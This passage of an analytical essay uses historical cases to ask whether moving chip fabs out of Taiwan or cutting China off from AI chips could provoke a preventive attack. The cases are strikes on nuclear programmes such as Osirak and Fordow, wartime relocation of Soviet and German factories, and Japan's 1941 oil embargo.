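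Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main nuclear facility when Israel bombed them, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. These cases fit what one might expect, that attackers prefer a programme with a single vulnerable site, but Fuhrmann also reports that many of the factors related to an attack's cost and chance of success were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the research, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), likewise found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. In the worked example's terms, leaders seem to have responded more to q, the chance that the rival's success would be decisive, than to the cost of a strike.

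These statistics are discouraging for anyone who hopes that dispersal will prevent an attack, but they may hide a real effect, because governments that expect an attack are the most likely to disperse their facilities. If dispersal halves the risk for countries that face twice the usual danger, those countries will be attacked about as often as others, and a comparison between countries will show no effect.

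*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines how well 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme modestly. Wartime attacks delayed it less, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. The successful attackers struck long before the threat was imminent. If a government waits until it knows whether its rival's lead is decisive, an attack may no longer work. Other statistical work finds that a country's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a bomb and falls sharply once it has one, so many attackers may wait too long.

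These findings are hard to apply to the United States and China. In Fuhrmann's survey, every attack on a non-nuclear state targeted a non-democracy, although several democracies also built or considered building a bomb. *Unfair fights*, a study of preventive conflict and new nuclear programmes, finds that such conflict is more likely when the sides start out very unequal, and that a rising state approaching parity is not especially dangerous. By these measures, an American attack on Chinese AI is more likely than a Chinese attack on American AI, but neither is very likely.

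Both countries also have nuclear weapons, unlike most of the targets in these studies. Some American officials called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Soviet leaders considered bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1969, but neither country attacked. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but this was during the Gulf War, and the missiles missed.

### Fordow and the zone of immunity

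Iran's decision to move some of its uranium enrichment into a mountain is the closest parallel to relocating chip production under threat. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs use. Iran's main enrichment plant, at Natanz, became public in 2002. By about 2007 Iran was secretly building a second one at Fordow, near the city of Qom, under about 80 to 90 metres of rock. It told international inspectors about the site in September 2009, days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it. Iran said it needed a backup plant because other countries were threatening to attack Natanz, which is much the same reason governments now give for building fabs outside Taiwan.

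Fordow had room for only about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while Iran planned about 50,000 for Natanz. But 3,000 could produce roughly enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb a year. In 2011 Iran announced that it would move its most advanced enrichment work to Fordow.

Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity", in which its nuclear programme would be so well buried and spread out that an attack would achieve little, even if Iran was still some way from a bomb. In November 2011 he suggested that less than a year was left before that point. By February 2012 the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, reportedly thought Israel was likely to attack that spring.

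Israel did not attack Iran in 2012, partly because the United States would still be able to strike after Israel no longer could. The United States had a 13.6-tonne bomb that only its bombers could carry, and it was improving the bomb to reach sites like Fordow. President Obama could therefore ask Israel to wait without asking it to rule out force. Many of Israel's military and intelligence chiefs also opposed an attack. New sanctions on Iranian oil offered another way to put pressure on Iran, and in 2015 Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow for 15 years.

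The United States left that agreement in 2018. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow the next year and by late 2022 was enriching uranium there to 60%, close to weapons grade. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, after badly damaging Iran's air defences and Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah the year before. It bombed Natanz but had no weapon that could destroy the halls at Fordow. Nine days later American bombers dropped 12 of their largest bombs on Fordow.

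Moving enrichment to Fordow seems to have brought forward the debate about an attack, but not the attack itself. War came more than 13 years after Barak first warned that time was running out, though Israel may have come close to attacking much earlier. In recordings leaked in 2015, Barak said that he and the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had wanted to attack in 2010, 2011 and 2012. By his account, the army chief said in 2010 that the forces were not ready, two ministers changed their minds in 2011, and in 2012 the timing clashed with a joint exercise with the Americans. If a few of the officials involved had been different people, Fordow might now be the standard example of relocation causing a war.

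Fordow's rock also protected Iran only against the weapons of the time. American specialists had studied the site since 2009 and developed a way to attack it, while Israel removed the defences around it. Distance and American nuclear weapons protect a fab in Arizona, and an attacker would find them much harder to overcome.

Fordow also affected who fought, because Israel could not destroy the site alone and so had a strong reason to bring the United States into the war. If fabs moved to America, an attack on them would likewise bring the United States into the conflict.

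Waiting was easier for Israel partly because it had a stronger ally that could attack later, and China has no such ally. But an attack on American soil would be far more dangerous for China than the attack on Iran was for Israel, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Iran also gained a route to a bomb by moving a small part of its planned enrichment capacity, whereas a country that moves 5% of its chip production is almost as vulnerable as before. The early stages of chip relocation should therefore be less alarming to a rival.

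Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which would fit in a few vehicles, and inspectors could not verify afterwards where it was. Anyone who wanted to sabotage an AI project would face a similar problem, since the owner of a trained model can copy it, which is even easier than moving uranium.

### Iraq after Osirak

Israel tried sabotage and assassination before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor's core in a French warehouse, and assassins later killed several people who worked on the project, but the work continued. Israel then bombed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it began operating, because a later strike might have released radioactive material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. The reactor's start-up date therefore gave Israel a deadline for attacking,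 and the opening of a chip packaging plant might set a similar deadline for a rival.

Iraq's Osiraq reactor was probably less dangerous than Israel believed. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made each year: about 8 kilograms according to the Israelis, 4 according to the French, 2 according to the Iraqis and 1 according to the CIA. Even the most advanced bomb design needed 5 kilograms, so making enough for a first bomb would have taken seven or eight months by the Israeli estimate and about five years by the CIA's. All these estimates assume that Iraq could have evaded inspections, but French technicians were on site every day and could have stopped the supply of fuel.

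After the attack, Saddam Hussein released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures may be unreliable, because the most detailed accounts come from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist whom others accuse of exaggerating. The KGB taught the Iraqis to spread out their buildings, hide sources of heat, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the frame standing for quick repairs. Iraq also remained in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere.

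Scholars disagree about whether the attack on the Osirak reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter thinks it caused no substantial delay and may have accelerated the programme. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, argues that the effects were mixed because the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme but also forced it onto a slower technical route. Even so, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb a decade later. The mixed verdict seems more convincing, because losing the reactor did make the engineering harder.

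In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombing missed important parts of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, which inspectors then had to find and destroy. An AI developer whose data centre had been bombed would have reasons similar to Iraq's to rebuild secretly in several places. It would have more trouble hiding a large training site, but it could recover faster because it could buy more of the same chips, whereas Iraq's scientists had to learn a new way of making bomb material.

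The bombing also ended the close foreign supervision that had made Osirak fairly safe. If a state carried out MAIM's threat of sabotage, its rival would probably expel the inspectors that MAIM's supporters also want.

### Moving factories in wartime

Two relocations during the Second World War show how quickly a country can restore production under attack. They provide little evidence about whether relocation provokes war, because both happened after the fighting had started.

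After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the Soviet government moved about 1,500 industrial enterprises east by rail between July and November, mostly to the Urals, Siberia, Central Asia and the Volga region. Monthly aircraft production fell from about 2,300 in September to about 600 in November, but soon recovered. Workers from the tank factory in Kharkov joined a railway-wagon works in the Urals and were making T-34 tanks there before the end of December.

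Germany dispersed its aircraft industry after American and British bombers attacked it heavily in February 1944. It planned to split 27 main aircraft works into more than 700 smaller ones, some of them in tunnels and forests. The American postwar survey of the bombing found that Germany produced more aircraft in March than in January. The table gives approximate output for both countries.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
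|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet aircraft | 10,600 | 15,700 | 25,400 | 34,900 | 40,300 |
| Soviet tanks | 2,800 | 6,600 | 24,400 | 24,100 | 29,000 |
| Soviet steel (million tonnes) | 18.3 | 17.9 | 8.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 |
| German aircraft | 10,800 | 12,000 | 15,500 | 25,000 | 40,000 |

Relocation does not explain all of this growth. The Soviet Union put almost all its resources into weapons and received materials from its allies. Germany concentrated on small fighters, which take less work than bombers, and forced prisoners to work in its underground factories under murderous conditions. Both countries also had buildings, power and trained workers available at many of the new sites. The Soviet Union had been building up heavy industry in the Urals since around 1930.

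Soviet steel production fared much worse than tank and aircraft production, and in 1942 it was less than half of what it had been in 1940. Workers could unbolt a lathe and put it on a train, but they could not move a blast furnace. AI servers are more like the lathes, and a fab is more like the furnace, although the fab's machines can in principle be moved. One extreme ultraviolet lithography machine weighs about 180 tonnes, takes months to install, and needs a clean, vibration-free building that takes years to construct.

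Germany's fighters also show how dispersing one stage can leave another exposed. Most of their fuel came from a few large plants that made it from coal and were much harder to disperse. The Allies began bombing these plants in May 1944, and their output of aviation fuel fell from 175,000 tonnes in April to 5,000 in September, the month German fighter production peaked. Germany ended up with thousands of aircraft it could not fly. A country with fabs in several places but all its packaging plants in Taiwan would be in a similar position. Dispersed factories also needed the railways to bring their parts together, and Allied bombing of the railways hurt them badly that autumn.

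An attacker can also strike during the move. Allied bombing of a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme led the Germans to ship the remaining stock home in February 1944. As Fuhrmann recounts, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake. A country that moved its chipmaking equipment all at once would run a similar risk, but new fabs abroad use new machines, and the old fabs keep running until the new ones work.

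### Japan and the oil embargo

Japan's attack in December 1941 is the best-known case of a supply cut leading to war. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In late July 1941, when Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, and oil sales soon stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar measures. Japan had roughly two years' supply in storage, or less if it went to war.

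Japan faced a deadline because its stockpile was shrinking, and the navy would be less able to fight each month it waited. In early September Japan's leaders agreed to be ready for war by late October while talks with Washington continued. The talks failed, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and South-East Asia a little over four months after the freeze.

Oil was one reason for Japan's hurry, and American shipbuilding was another. The United States had begun to build a much larger fleet in 1940, and the Japanese navy expected to have about 70% of American strength in late 1941 but only about 30% by 1944. Japan had also been at war in China since 1937 and, even before the embargo, had considered seizing South-East Asia. The embargo probably affected the date of the attack more than it affected Japan's ambitions. Chinese leaders might similarly treat chip controls as a reason to act sooner on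 their decades-old claim to Taiwan.

But losing access to chips creates a weaker deadline than losing access to oil. Japan's ships burned their fuel, while China's installed chips will keep working for years even if it can buy no more. China would fall behind its rivals, but it wouldn't run out of computing power. It also has a growing chip industry of its own, whereas Japan produced very little oil.

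Japan could also get oil by conquest. Retreating Dutch forces wrecked many of the oil installations in the East Indies, but Japanese engineers repaired them. The islands produced about 65 million barrels in 1940, 26 million in 1942 and almost 50 million in 1943. Pham and Scholten rightly contrast these oil fields with chip fabs, which China could not get running again without foreign help. Japan's experience is therefore a poor guide to whether China would invade to obtain chips, but a somewhat better guide to whether a supply cut would make Chinese leaders feel that waiting would weaken their position.

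President Roosevelt's order allowed Japan to apply for licences to buy oil, but American officials then refused to release the money to pay for it. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies also works through individual licences. If officials refused nearly all the applications, China would face an almost complete cut-off that no president had announced, and its leaders would probably assume it was deliberate.

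### The attacks that did not happen

Attacks are overrepresented in the record these cases come from, because a bombed reactor appears in every history of the subject while a decision against bombing may stay secret for decades. Fuhrmann and Kreps reduce this problem by also counting attacks that states seriously considered, many of which Fuhrmann describes. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and the Clinton administration considered attacking North Korea's.

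Researchers know about these plans because archives opened or officials talked, which happens much more often in some countries than in others. Barak's account of 2010 to 2012 became public only through a leak. Little comparable material is available from Beijing, the government that matters most for Taiwan.

Missing cases can greatly change the estimated rate of attack. Suppose the record contains 20 closing windows, of which ten ended in an attack and ten in restraint, for an apparent attack rate of 50%. If historians have missed four cases of restraint for every one they found, the true rate is ten in 60, or about 17%. Covert sabotage is also easy to miss, so states may go to war over a closing window less often than the record suggests and interfere covertly more often.

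The gap in the data is even larger for relocation. The Soviet Union began building heavy industry in the Urals partly to put it beyond an invader's reach. Germany did not attack for another decade, and historians do not usually list the new factories among its reasons. Other countries have presumably moved important industries away from a threatened border while their rivals did nothing, but nobody seems to have collected such cases. Without them, we cannot calculate how often relocation leads to an attack.
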